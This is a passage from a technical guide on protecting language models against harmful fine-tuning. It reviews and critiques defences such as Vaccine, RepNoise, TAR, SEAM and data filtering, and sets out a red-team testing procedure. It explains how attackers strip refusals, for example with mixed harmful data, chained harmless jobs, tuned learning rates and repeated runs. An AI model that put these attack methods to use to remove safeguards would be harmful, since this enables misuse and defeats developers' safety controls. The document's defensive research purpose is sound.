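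Published detection rates rarely meet this condition. The 56.2% rate in Step 3 comes closer than most because the attacks had all passed OpenAI's existing checks, but another provider's checks would let different attacks through.

The later rates can also be based on very few jobs. If the provider had started with 50 hostile jobs in this example, only six would have reached the final test. The provider can add jobs that it already knows will pass the screen, as long as it uses them only to measure the later layers.

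One layer can also make another more effective. Huang and colleagues measured a moderation model that missed 7.71% of harmful examples and wrongly flagged 3.64% of harmless ones. If it filtered a file of 1,000 examples, 250 of them harmful, about 19 harmful and 723 harmless examples would remain, and the harmful share would fall from 25% to 2.6%. In Yi and colleagues' tests, plain mixing did badly at 25% but well at 5%, so the simple combination of filtering and mixing might be enough for a careless customer, but might not be for a hostile one, who would choose examples that the filter tends to miss.

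The same calculation is needed for harmless jobs. If the screen rejects 2% of them and the final test rejects 3% of the rest (again, invented numbers), the service rejects about 5% of harmless jobs overall, even though neither layer looks especially strict.

### The May 2026 survey's experiments

Li and colleagues tested several defences on small Llama and Qwen models (one to four billion parameters). Two of the defences, SaLoRA and Lisa, are meant to preserve refusals during a customer's training run. For both, the simulated user supplied the data and the training recipe stayed fixed.

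SaLoRA restricts LoRA's changes to directions that should not affect safety. The survey tested it on 5,000 ordinary Alpaca examples, and then on 5,000 examples, 250 of them openly harmful. The table gives the share of 100 harmful requests that each model refused.

| Model and training data | Original model | Trained without SaLoRA | Trained with SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, ordinary data | 82% | 95% | 99% |
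| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, ordinary data | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 5% harmful data | 82% | 4% | 16% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, 5% harmful data | 100% | 6% | 12% |

Li and colleagues conclude that SaLoRA maintains safety well under benign fine-tuning. The undefended runs make that hard to accept as it stands. Ordinary training barely damaged Qwen's refusals and increased Llama's, so SaLoRA had little to preserve. The difference between 95% and 99% is four requests. A model that refuses more harmful requests than the original did might also refuse more harmless ones, which the survey didn't measure.

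In the runs with harmful data, SaLoRA prevented about 15% of the damage on Llama and 6% on Qwen. Li and colleagues rightly say that this is far from enough to stop an attack. Huang and colleagues list SaLoRA among the defences originally tested only on benign data, so a provider that relied on those tests would have had no warning of this weakness.

In the test of Lisa, the user could submit 2,000 film-review examples, 200 of them harmful, and the provider trained for 20 epochs. The harmful score fell from 89.0% without Lisa to 78.5% with it on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and from 90.0% to 77.5% on Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The survey's text refers to five models, but its table gives results for only three.

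The survey also reports that Lisa left task accuracy largely unaffected, but its figures can't show whether Lisa protects a customer's results. Without Lisa, all three models scored exactly 53.0% on a task with two possible answers, where guessing would give about 50%. The smallest of these models reached 95.5% on the same task in a different experiment in the survey, so either the training failed to teach the task here or the scoring didn't parse the answers correctly.

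Yi and colleagues also tested Lisa on film reviews with 10% harmful data, where it cut the harmful score by about half, from 51.0% to 26.8%. The reduction in the survey was closer to an eighth. The survey's jobs went through four times as many training examples in total (2,000 examples for 20 epochs, against 1,000 for 10), which may explain the gap, but the two teams also used different models and judges. A provider should test Lisa at its own settings before relying on either figure.

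A third experiment tested what a customer could do by uploading only ten harmless questions with answers and running two jobs in a row, the second starting from the model the first produced. On 50 harmful requests, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74% to 6%, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct's fell from 100% to 22%. The survey also gives attack success rates of 94% to 100% for three other models, but those models had no safety training and refused almost nothing before the attack.

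Li and colleagues conclude that screening the data's content is unlikely to stop such a customer, and the experiment supports this. The result doesn't show that a whole service would fail, because the experiment didn't include testing the model before serving it. Even a basic test should detect a model that refuses only 6% of harmful requests.

### How closely the tests match a real service

Yi and colleagues' evaluation of gradient surgery is more thorough than the survey's tests in most respects, but neither covers everything a provider would need. Yi and colleagues' evaluation covers three models, three tasks and five proportions of harmful data, and always includes an undefended run.

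| | SaLoRA, tested by Li and colleagues | Lisa, tested by Li and colleagues | Gradient surgery, tested by Yi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run with harmless data only | Yes | No | Not in the main results |
| Harmful share of the data | 5% | 10% | 5–25% |
| User can change the learning rate or epochs | No | No | No |
| Task performance | Not measured | Measured, but close to guessing | Measured on three tasks |
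| Wrong refusals | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Cost per job | Not measured | Not measured | Measured |

All three tests fit a service that takes a file, offers no settings and doesn't screen the data. As Step 1 showed, OpenAI's service never quite fitted that description, and Tinker is much further from it.

These tests also didn't screen the training data. The harmful examples were openly harmful, and a content filter would probably have blocked many of them. The tests therefore measure each method on jobs that a real service might have already stopped, so the rates shouldn't be used in a calculation like the one above. A better test would first run the harmful data through a public moderation model and train only on the examples that passed.

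### Simulated services and live ones

Most researchers have to simulate a hosted service on an open model, as Step 1 suggests for repeating OpenAI experiments. This works well for comparing training-stage methods, because the researcher can repeat each job, switch the method on and off, and inspect the weights afterwards. The simulation can also predict what will happen on a live service that offers the same public model. For example, the attack settings in the Tinker test came from experiments on local hardware and worked without further adjustment.

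Results from an open stand-in may not carry over to a closed model, whose safety training, size and recipe may all differ. Results can vary widely even between open models of similar size. Averaged over five proportions of harmful data, BackdoorAlign (which Yi and colleagues call BESA) cut the harmful score from 53.1% to 6.0% on Llama-3-8B, but only from 45.5% to 42.1% on Qwen2.5-7B. Gradient surgery was more consistent, with average scores between 2.9% and 5.8% on three models. This gives some reason to expect it to work on a fourth, but the provider should still test it on the model it sells. A simulation also can't measure the effect of private filters, account checks or human reviewers.

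Only a test on the live service, preferably run with the provider's permission, can cover those, and its results go out of date. After the first studies of harmful fine-tuning, OpenAI and Google began filtering customers' data, which Huang and colleagues write invalidated the original attacks. Google's new limits on learning rate and batch size had a similar effect on any test that relied on lower values. Providers also sometimes shut a service down, as OpenAI is doing.

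A report of a live result should therefore include the details that Step 1 recommends for OpenAI experiments, plus the stage at which the service stopped each job. A provider can keep a small, fixed set of hostile and harmless jobs and rerun them whenever it changes the model or a filter. It should also add new hostile jobs each time, because a filter tuned on the old jobs may improve on those without improving on others.

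## Step 5: understand the methods built into the weights before release

A hostile user with the weights can skip every protection that acts during or after fine-tuning, so the only safeguards left are those the developer trained into the weights before release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard. The realistic aim is to make harmful fine-tuning require more data and compute than most attackers are willing to use.

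### Why the order of moves matters

The developer commits first. It publishes one fixed set of weights and can't change them afterwards, whereas the attacker can study those weights before choosing the data and the training recipe. If $S$ measures how safe a model is and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of attacks that someone can afford, the developer's problem is

$$\max_{\theta}\ \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}}\ S\big(a(\theta)\big),$$

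where $a(\theta)$ is the model after attack $a$. The minimum is on the inside because the attacker picks the worst attack for the particular weights on offer.

A developer could train its defence for longer, but Zloczower and colleagues argue that this can't solve the problem, because the attacker acts later and can run a longer attack. A failed attack also leaves the downloaded file intact, so the attacker can start again with different settings.

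A defence has to withstand attacks only up to a certain cost. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) assume that nobody will spend a large fraction of the original training cost on an attack, since they could train their own model without safeguards for that much. Researchers have tested only attacks far below that limit. In practice, developers replace $\mathcal{A}$ with a much smaller set of attacks that they can describe or simulate, and the methods below differ mainly in which attacks that set includes.

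*Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) uses four conditions for a successful defence, and resistance is only one of them. A defence should increase the number of training steps an attack needs (resistance), leave the model's ordinary abilities alone, work against harmful examples the developer didn't use, and still let honest users fine-tune the model for harmless tasks.

### Two strategies and four templates

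An attacker wants a model that is both harmful and capable, so a defence can target either property. Zloczower and colleagues sort fifteen methods on this basis. Twelve use what they call anchoring, which is meant to make training on harmful data ineffective. The other three use self-destruction, which lets the harmful training proceed but is meant to make it ruin the model's general ability.

The fifteen methods also follow four mathematical templates, each representing the future attacker in a different way.

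| Template | Anchoring methods | Self-destruction methods |
|---|---|---|
| A region that is stable under bounded changes | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, LoX, AntiDote | None |
| Removal of harmful information | RepNoise, KT-IPA | None |
| A simulated future attack | TAR, MLAC, Booster, Antibody (its first part only), KT-IPA | CTRAP |
| A trained link between harmful and benign learning | None | SEAM, SDD |

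KT-IPA appears twice because it combines two templates. The boundaries are a little loose elsewhere too. For example, Zloczower and colleagues put AntiDote in the first row of their table but discuss it in the text as a simulated attack.

Every template starts from an ordinary alignment loss, $L_{\text{align}}$, which is low when the model refuses harmful requests and does well on harmless ones. In the formulas below, $L_{\text{cap}}$ is the loss on harmless tasks alone, and $L_{\text{harm}}$ is the loss on harmful answers, which is low when the model readily produces them.

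### A stable region: Vaccine

The first template trains the model to stay aligned even after the worst change of a limited size:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \rho} L_{\text{align}}(\theta + \delta) + \lambda L_{\text{cap}}(\theta).$$

The change $\delta$ can apply to the weights or the model's internal activations, $\rho$ limits its size, and $\lambda$ sets how much ordinary ability counts.

In *Vaccine*, Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) found that fine-tuning on partly harmful data shifts the activations that the model produces for its original safety examples, and that more harmful data shifts them further. They suspected that this drift breaks the refusals, so they trained the model to tolerate it.

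Each training step runs the model twice on a batch of harmful requests paired with safe answers. The first pass finds the gradient $g_l$ of the loss with respect to the activations at each layer $l$, which is the direction that would damage the safe answers fastest. Vaccine then scales these gradients to a fixed total length:

$$\epsilon_l = \rho\,\frac{g_l}{\lVert (g_1, \ldots, g_L)\rVert}.$$

If a model had two layers with one activation each and the gradients were 3 and 4, their combined length would be 5. With $\rho = 2$, Vaccine would add 1.2 to the first activation and 1.6 to the second. The second pass runs the same batch with these amounts added, and the optimizer updates the weights so that the model gives the safe answers despite the change.

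The direction of the change matters. At $\rho = 2$, the model had a harmful score of 49.0% and a task accuracy of 93.6% after a customer's fine-tuning. When Huang and colleagues added random noise instead, one setting gave a harmful score of 56.0% and a task accuracy of 73.8%, both worse.

*Targeted Vaccine* (2024) applies the changes only to selected layers, because storing activations, gradients and perturbations for every layer takes a lot of GPU memory.

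Vaccine is designed for an attacker who is a customer of a hosted service and uploads a dataset containing some harmful examples, while the provider does the training. The main experiments used a learning rate of only 0.00001. A rate this low is more likely than a higher one to keep the model within the range of changes that Vaccine prepared it for. Someone with the weights can use a higher rate, and nothing in the method accounts for that.

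### Removing harmful information: RepNoise

Rosati and colleagues start from evidence that safety training mostly routes around harmful material in the model and leaves it in place. Their method, RepNoise, tries to remove the material itself. It follows the second template:

$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) - \beta L_{\text{harm}}(\theta) + \alpha R_{\text{noise}}(\theta).$$

The minus sign means that training raises the loss on harmful answers. $R_{\text{noise}}$ measures how far the model's activations on harmful text are from random noise, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the two terms.

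The developer trains the model on harmless examples to preserve its ordinary abilities. The developer also trains it on harmful questions paired with harmful answers, to make those answers less probable and to push the activations at every layer towards samples of Gaussian noise. If the activations for a harmful text look like noise whatever the text contains, the later layers have little information from which to produce an answer.

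RepNoise includes a noise term because making harmful answers less probable was a shallow fix. It changed mostly the last layers, and the earlier ones still held the harmful information. RepNoise spread its changes more evenly across the layers, and its protection depended on the early ones. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, Rosati and colleagues scored the undefended model 0.47 after a mild attack and the RepNoise model 0.08. When they froze the first ten or so layers while building the defence, the score was 0.73, so no protection remained.

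A simple classifier trained to tell harmful inputs from harmless ones using the model's activations was less accurate on the RepNoise model, which supports the claim that some information was gone. But a simple classifier can only find information in a simple form, so the rest of the network may still be able to use information that the classifier missed.

These methods assume an attacker who has the weights and fine-tunes them on harmful examples without interference from the developer. Their main limitation is that the attacker's data have to resemble the developer's own. RepNoise held up against types of harm that Rosati and colleagues had left out of its training, as long as the examples came from the same dataset, BeaverTails. It could fail when the attacker switched to a different set of harmful questions, and a real attacker has no reason to use the developer's dataset.

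### Simulating the attack: TAR

The third template has the developer attack its own model during training and then improve whatever comes out:

$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta'), \qquad \theta' = \text{SimulatedAttack}(\theta).$$

$R$ is a penalty on the attacked model $\theta'$. If $R$ penalizes the loss of refusals, the method is a form of anchoring. CTRAP uses the same template for self-destruction, training the attacked model to output a fixed error token on ordinary conversation.

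TAR, the method from Tamirisa and colleagues, has two phases. The developer first adds an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training or a method that suppresses knowledge of a dangerous subject. The second phase then repeats this cycle:

1. Choose a type of fine-tuning attack and run it on the current model for 64 steps.
2. Measure the penalty on the attacked model and find the gradient that would reduce it.
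3. Apply that gradient to the weights from before the attack.
4. In the same update, train on harmless text and keep the model's activations on it close to their earlier values.

In step 3, TAR approximates the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. Changing the starting weights would also change the course of the attack, but calculating exactly how would take a great deal of computation. Suppose a model has a single weight of 1, the attack moves it to 1.5, and the penalty's gradient at 1.5 is 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, TAR changes the original weight from 1 to 0.8. The next cycle runs a new attack from 0.8.

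The choice of penalty made a large difference. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to make the attacker's loss as high as possible, it learned to produce a huge loss in the attacker's first few steps, after which the attack recovered. For dangerous knowledge, they instead rewarded the attacked model for being uncertain about the next word, measured by the entropy of its predictions. This eventually worked along the whole simulated attack. For refusals, they used the DPO loss, which favours a refusal over a harmful answer.

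TAR assumes an attacker who has full access to the weights but only enough computing power for perhaps 500 steps of fine-tuning. The developer's simulated attacks last only 64 steps, so the method relies on the resistance learned from them holding for several hundred. Tamirisa and colleagues also tested attacks that differed from the simulated ones, and found that resistance varied when the attacker trained only a small set of added parameters or used some unfamiliar learning rates.

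The knowledge version also worked much better than the refusal version. After tampering, the biosecurity model answered 35.2% of the test questions correctly, compared with 70.5% for the undefended model and 25% for guessing. The refusal version only cut the average attack success rate from 72.5% to 63.9%.

### Linking harmful and benign learning: SEAM

The fourth template adds a term that ties progress on harmful data to damage elsewhere:

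$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + L_{\text{link}}(\theta).$$

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, do this with the directions of two gradients. Let $g_h$ be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and $g_b$ the gradient on benign ones. Their method, SEAM, uses the cosine similarity between them as the link:

$$L_{\text{link}}(\theta) = \frac{g_h \cdot g_b}{\lVert g_h\rVert\,\lVert g_b\rVert}.$$

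Minimising it makes the gradients point in opposite directions. If an attacker takes a small step of size $\eta$ to reduce the harmful loss, the benign loss changes by about $-\eta\, g_h \cdot g_b$. With $g_h = (2, -1)$, $g_b = (-1, 1)$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the harmful loss falls by about 0.5 and the benign loss rises by about 0.3. SEAM builds into the model the same kind of conflict that gradient surgery, from Step 2, removes from a training run.

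The full method has two more terms. One raises the loss on harmful answers, so an attacker needs more training steps, which do more damage to the model. The other trains the model to refuse harmful requests, which also keeps the training stable. Without the refusal term, the model's general performance fell almost to the level of guessing before anyone attacked it.

For each update, the developer draws one batch of harmful answers, one of refusals and one of benign examples. Calculating how the weights affect the angle between two gradients would normally require second derivatives, which are impractical to compute for a large model. SEAM instead estimates this effect by moving the weights a tiny distance, computing the gradients again and taking the difference.

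Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who has the weights, chooses the learning rate and optimizer, and fine-tunes on harmful examples. Under their strongest attack, the model's average score on general benchmarks fell from about 51% to below 30%, and its harmful answers became uninformative.

Wang and colleagues also report that the destroyed model was extremely hard to restore, but an attacker can go back to the original download, so this protects less than it seems to. The attacker loses one training run and learns that the settings were too aggressive. They can then add benign examples or look for an update that improves harmful answers without the collapse. Wang and colleagues tried a few attacks of this kind, including one that trained on benign tasks at the same time, and SEAM resisted them. They leave attacks designed to preserve the model's capabilities to future work, though a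 determined attacker would probably try those early.

SDD, the other method with this template, works through the data instead of the gradients. It trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but unrelated text. Later training on real harmful answers has to undo this behavior, and undoing it is supposed to damage the model's general ability to follow instructions.

All four templates assume limits on the attacker that no one can enforce after release. An attacker can train the model outside the region Vaccine covers, train for longer than TAR's simulated attacks, choose data unlike RepNoise's, or look for a way around SEAM's link. Step 6 examines how much protection remains when attackers do this.

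### Filtering the pretraining data

The fifteen methods all start with a model that has already learned the dangerous material. A developer can instead try to prevent that learning by removing the material from the original training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text.

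They wanted the models to lack expert knowledge related to biological weapons. For safety, they measured this with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about related but fairly harmless biology. The filter has two stages:

- A keyword list, which a language model drew up from 24,453 biology papers, catches any document containing at least two of the listed terms. About 92% of the pretraining documents pass at this stage, which needs only a cheap text search.
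- A small classifier reads the remaining documents and decides which ones really concern the dangerous subject. O'Brien and colleagues trained it on about 198,000 labelled documents.

The strong version skips the classifier and removes everything the keyword list catches, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.36% in a shorter final phase with more specialised text. The weak version uses the classifier in the final phase and removes 4.96% there, so it keeps nearly half of the documents the keyword list catches in that phase. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train a model.

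The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology text, more than ten times as much as the best methods applied after pretraining could resist. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't bring back the biology knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its activations on harmful text.

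This is the strongest resistance of any method in this step, but 10,000 fine-tuning steps isn't much for a serious attacker, since the attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that good training data may be harder to get than computing time, because the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. Nobody yet knows how much expert text an attacker would need.

There are other reasons for caution. The models were weak for their size, and O'Brien and colleagues stopped training them once the unfiltered version could answer half of the WMDP-Bio questions. A larger model might piece together more from the documents that remain after filtering. OpenAI also tried filtering its training data for GPT-OSS, but this proved ineffective in a later test, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. The details of the filter seem to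 matter a great deal, and developers rarely publish them.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about the dangerous subject to the training data. This gave no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the models' scores on the biology questions, perhaps because even false biology made them more familiar with the topic.

### Missing knowledge and trained refusal

If a model has learned an answer but refuses to give it, fine-tuning only has to remove the refusal. If the model never learned the answer, an attacker has to teach it the subject, even if it doesn't refuse.

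Filtering therefore doesn't preserve safety behaviour in the sense used so far. O'Brien and colleagues' models had no instruction training, so they had no trained refusals to preserve. If a developer added refusals to a filtered model, fine-tuning could remove them as easily as from an unfiltered one, but losing them would do less harm in the one subject the filter covered.

This also determines which harms filtering can address.

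| Type of harm | Can filtering help? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Expert help across a whole field of science or engineering | Yes, on current evidence | The knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the documents |
| Help with a very narrow scientific topic | Results so far are poor | Removing a narrow topic has not produced lasting ignorance of it |
| Toxic language, or willingness to help with harmful requests | No | The model needs little special knowledge to do these things |
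| Dangerous information that the user pastes in or the model finds online | No | The model can use information that it never learned |
| Hacking and other skills that also have good uses | Unknown | The harmful and useful knowledge overlap |

The third row covers much everyday misuse. A scam message or a threatening letter needs only ordinary writing ability, which no developer can filter out. Experiments on toxic text have found that models trained on filtered data were sometimes easier to trick with certain prompts. One explanation is that a model needs to train on some examples of bad behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues think this applies to attitudes and habits but not to precise facts.

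The fourth row uses 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when they could read the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking stopped this, so the two methods cover different weaknesses. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. The practical danger is limited when the information is easy to find, because a person could read the same abstract without the model's help.

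### What the protection costs

Each method's developers measured the losses it causes on different models and tests, so the figures below are good enough to judge roughly how large the losses are, but not to rank the methods precisely.

| Method | Reported cost in ability |
|---|---|
| Vaccine | Accuracy on a customer's task fell from 94.4% to 93.4% on average, compared with ordinary safety training |
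| RepNoise | The average score on five general benchmarks fell from about 56% to 55% |
| TAR, for dangerous knowledge | Accuracy on unrelated subjects fell by 10.6 percentage points on average |
| TAR, for refusals | The score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 8.1 to 6.3 |
| SEAM | The average score on four general benchmarks fell from 51.6% to 50.8% |
| Pretraining filter | O'Brien and colleagues found no loss outside biology |

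TAR causes notably large losses in general ability. In the biosecurity version, accuracy on unrelated subjects fell from 67.3% to 54.7%, which many developers would find unacceptable. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes a general pattern in which methods that survive repeated fine-tuning tend to make models lose a lot of knowledge and fluency. Filtering is the main exception so far.

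The developer can often make a model's safety training harder to undo by accepting some loss of ability. When Huang and colleagues raised Vaccine's $\rho$ from 0.01 to 10, the harmful score after a customer's fine-tuning fell from 54.4% to 44.2%, but task accuracy also fell from 94.4% to 89.0%. Anyone comparing two methods should therefore check that their developers accepted a similar loss of ability.

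Honest users also need to be able to train the model. When trained on harmless tasks, models defended with RepNoise or SEAM scored close to the undefended model on most of them. SEAM also wrongly refused 16% of safe prompts, compared with 24% for the original model. The most important test for careless users mixes a few harmful examples into ordinary data, because a self-destructing model might collapse even though the user meant no harm. With up to 20% harmful data and a fairly low learning rate, SEAM's general score barely changed.

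The developer does the extra computing, usually once per model. Vaccine roughly doubles the time for each step of safety training, and SEAM's link roughly triples its training time. TAR's biosecurity version ran 750 cycles, so simulating a fresh 64-step attack in each would take at least 48,000 extra steps. Filtering takes little computing, but the developer has to decide on it before pretraining starts, so a company that builds on somebody else's model can't add it later.

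### As one layer of a hosted service

A hosted provider can use all of these methods too. The protection is already in the model when a customer's fine-tuning job begins, so it adds no overhead to that job. Wang and colleagues see this as a reason to prefer this kind of protection even for closed models.

Unlike a publisher of weights, the provider can also enforce the method's assumptions. TAR assumes that attackers will stop after about 500 steps. With open weights that is a guess, but a provider can cap each job at 500 steps and set a maximum learning rate. It would also have to stop customers from fine-tuning the result of an earlier job, or count the steps across all of their jobs.

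Adding a second defense during the customer's training can help, but the combination also needs to be tested for task performance. Huang and colleagues combined Vaccine with a penalty on changes to the weights that mattered most for safety. On school mathematics, the strongest penalty reduced the harmful score from 69.4% to 42.8%, but accuracy fell from 20.2% to 6.2%, so the model learned very little of the customer's task.

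The main weakness of filtering is that a filtered model can still use information in its prompt, but a hosted provider can benefit from this. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could connect the model to a database of sensitive biology for trusted users only. A vaccine researcher would then get expert help, while anonymous customers would use the filtered model without the database.

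## Step 6: test a method meant for a weight release

The developers of the methods in Step 5 mostly tested them against a limited set of attacks with fixed settings. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) repeated some of these tests on RepNoise and TAR and found that very small changes to the tests could reverse the results. They attacked the developers' published models and mostly kept to the developers' own threat models, so unfairly strong attacks can't explain the failures.

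### How small changes reversed two results

The original code for testing RepNoise always presented the training examples in the same order, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most damaging run made the RepNoise model almost as harmful as an undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat after the same attack.

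They also reran three attacks on the biosecurity version of TAR. TAR's developers had reported that two of these failed completely and that the third raised the model's accuracy on the biology questions only to about 45%. In five runs, each attack raised accuracy above 60% at least once, not far below the undefended model's score.

An attacker whose run fails can start another, so the result that matters is the worst of several runs. Five runs may be too few to reveal a weakness. If an attack succeeds in one run out of five on average, all five runs will fail about a third of the time ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$), and all of ten runs will fail about a tenth of the time.

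The training software also mattered. RepNoise's developers tested their method with attack code that trained the model to predict the prompts and padding (filler tokens that make examples equally long) as well as the harmful answers. Qi and colleagues switched to a widely used Hugging Face trainer and trained only on the answers. The attack then succeeded more consistently and RepNoise gave no protection, so the method had looked strong partly because the original attack was poor.

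Under some of the original TAR settings, the loss jumped during the first few updates, which were probably large enough to damage the model too badly for it to relearn anything. When Qi and colleagues raised the learning rate more slowly and then lowered it gradually, the attack recovered most of the missing knowledge in every run. They found this weakness by plotting the loss during training, which takes almost no effort and should be routine.

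Two other problems came from how the original tests measured and reported success. An early version of TAR scored about 25% on the biology questions, the level of guessing, when it was scored only on which answer letter it rated most likely. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers, it scored over 45% before anyone had attacked it. A later version fixed this but became too cautious about harmless biology. TAR's developers had also averaged their results over 28 attacks, so the two that used LoRA had little effect on the average, even though both largely broke the defence.

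Finally, Qi and colleagues tested whether the two methods had removed anything. Training the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples brought back much of its harmful behaviour, and training the TAR model on text its developers had wanted it to remember brought back most of its knowledge of dangerous biology. If knowledge returns after training that didn't teach it, the method must have hidden it rather than removed it. The filtered models in Step 5 passed a similar check with Wikipedia text, which is one reason to take their resistance more seriously.

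### The procedure

A test for a weight release should avoid these failures and also cover attacks that the defence's developer didn't think of. It has six steps:

1. As in Step 4, run every attack on both the defended model and an undefended copy, with the same data, settings and number of attempts.
2. Start with tampering that needs no training, because it is the cheapest for an attacker to try.
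3. For several kinds of fine-tuning attack, search over the training settings.
4. Repeat the most damaging runs with different random seeds, and continue them well past the point where the defence's developer stopped.
5. Measure harm and capability throughout, and set aside any attacked model that has lost too much capability to be useful.
6. Report the worst remaining result for each of the two models.

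In symbols, let $\mathcal{A}_B$ be the attacks that cost at most $B$, $S(\cdot)$ the harm score and $C(\cdot)$ the capability score. The tester wants

$$H_B(\theta) = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_B} S\big(a(\theta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C\big(a(\theta)\big) \ge (1-\kappa)\,C(\theta),$$

where $\kappa$ is the largest acceptable loss of capability. The protection at budget $B$ is then $H_B(\theta_{\text{undefended}}) - H_B(\theta_{\text{defended}})$. If the undefended copy reaches 0.88 and the defended model 0.76, the defence is worth 0.12 at that budget, however low its score was on the day of release.

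Testers have to make the same number of attempts on the defended model and the undefended copy, because the best of 40 runs will usually beat the best of 10 through luck alone. A tester who tries many settings on the defended model but runs the undefended copy once will make the defence look weaker than it is. Reusing the settings that worked on the undefended copy makes the defence look stronger than it is, since other settings may work better against the defended model.

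### Searching over training settings

TamperBench, the toolkit from Hossain and colleagues, automates most of this search. They used it to test 21 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, five of which had added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. For each pairing of a fine-tuning attack and a model, the software ran 40 trials, using the results of earlier trials to choose later ones. It varied the learning rate between 0.000001 and 0.001, the number of steps between 16 and 1,024, the learning-rate schedule, the prompt format and, for LoRA, the rank.

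The ninth kind of attack, which changes the model's internal representation of a prompt but not the weights, was run without a search because each run took seven to eight times as much computing. Its scores are therefore more likely than the others' to understate what an attacker could do.

TamperBench allows a loss of up to 10% in MMLU-Pro score. Within that limit, every model, including the five with defences, had a worst-case StrongREJECT score above 0.74. The attacks that trained on harmful data were closer in strength than one might expect.

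| Kind of tampering | Average StrongREJECT score |
|---|---|
| Harmful examples with text that gives the model a competing reason to answer | 0.84 |
| Harmful examples, full fine-tuning | 0.82 |
| Harmful examples, LoRA | 0.81 |
| Harmful examples with a hidden trigger | 0.79 |
| Harmful examples in French | 0.76 |
| Harmful examples with text that changes the style of the request | 0.76 |

Training on harmless text still raised harm scores, with both full fine-tuning and LoRA. The attack on internal representations had comparatively mild effects on the models with seven or eight billion parameters.

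The first attack in the table was the most damaging for 14 of the 21 models, so a tester who tried only plain harmful fine-tuning would usually underestimate the worst-case damage, though often only slightly. Plain LoRA is a sensible starting point if hardware is limited, because it came within 0.03 of the strongest attack on average and needs far less memory.

A further experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct suggests that any extra effort is better put into adding harmful examples than into trying more optimizers. A wider choice of optimizers didn't produce a stronger LoRA attack. Raising the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000 lifted the best scores from about 0.63 to about 0.70.

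Most of these models are small, but larger size doesn't seem to protect a model. In a shorter search of 30 trials using LoRA, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, both higher than the eight-billion-parameter models in the same families. A larger model may score higher because it gives better answers once it stops refusing. Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.76 over the malicious attacks and Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 0.84, although they refused about equally often. The smaller model's answers were vaguer and less convincing, so its lower score doesn't indicate a stronger safeguard.

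The choice of judge also affects the scores. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.85 over the malicious attacks when GPT-4o mini applied the StrongREJECT rubric, and 0.76 when a small model trained for the task did the scoring. Both are legitimate versions of the same measure, so a difference of 0.09 between two papers could come entirely from the judge.

### Applying the capability limit

Hossain and colleagues measured capability on 560 MMLU-Pro questions. For a model that answers 45% correctly, the 10% limit allows a loss of 4.5 percentage points, while the sampling error of a single score is about two points. A few attacked models will land on the wrong side of the limit by chance, so any that come close to it are worth retesting with more questions.

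The choice of baseline also matters. TamperBench compares each attacked model with the same model just before the attack, which can mislead if the defence has already damaged the model. The public TAR model scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Some of the gap arose because TAR often failed to give an answer letter, but it still scored only 24% when a language model marked its answers more generously. TAR lowered the worst-case harm score by 0.12, one of the few clear improvements in the benchmark, but few developers would accept such a large loss of capability.

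It is better to keep TamperBench's rule and report, next to the harm score, how much capability the defence removed before any attack. If the undefended model were the only baseline, almost every attack on TAR would fail the capability limit, and a defence that ruined the model completely would get a perfect result.

### Defences under a weak and a full attack

Hossain and colleagues also built seven defences themselves and applied each to three models, using the settings from the original papers. CTRL, which rewrites training data, and T-Vaccine, the targeted version of Vaccine, lowered the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to 7–9%, below the 10% expected from guessing. The malicious attacks still averaged at least 0.70. Four others, including Booster and SDD, ended within 0.04 of the undefended average on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model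 and had no effect on the other two.

This may be partly a failure to reproduce the methods. Hossain and colleagues trained CTRL for five epochs instead of the original 50, and plain training on the same data lowered MMLU-Pro scores just as much as CTRL did. They couldn't confirm, with either their own code or the original, that the RSN-Tune defence worked even against the benign fine-tuning it was meant for. The results for the five publicly released defended models are better evidence on this point because the methods' own developers built the defences.

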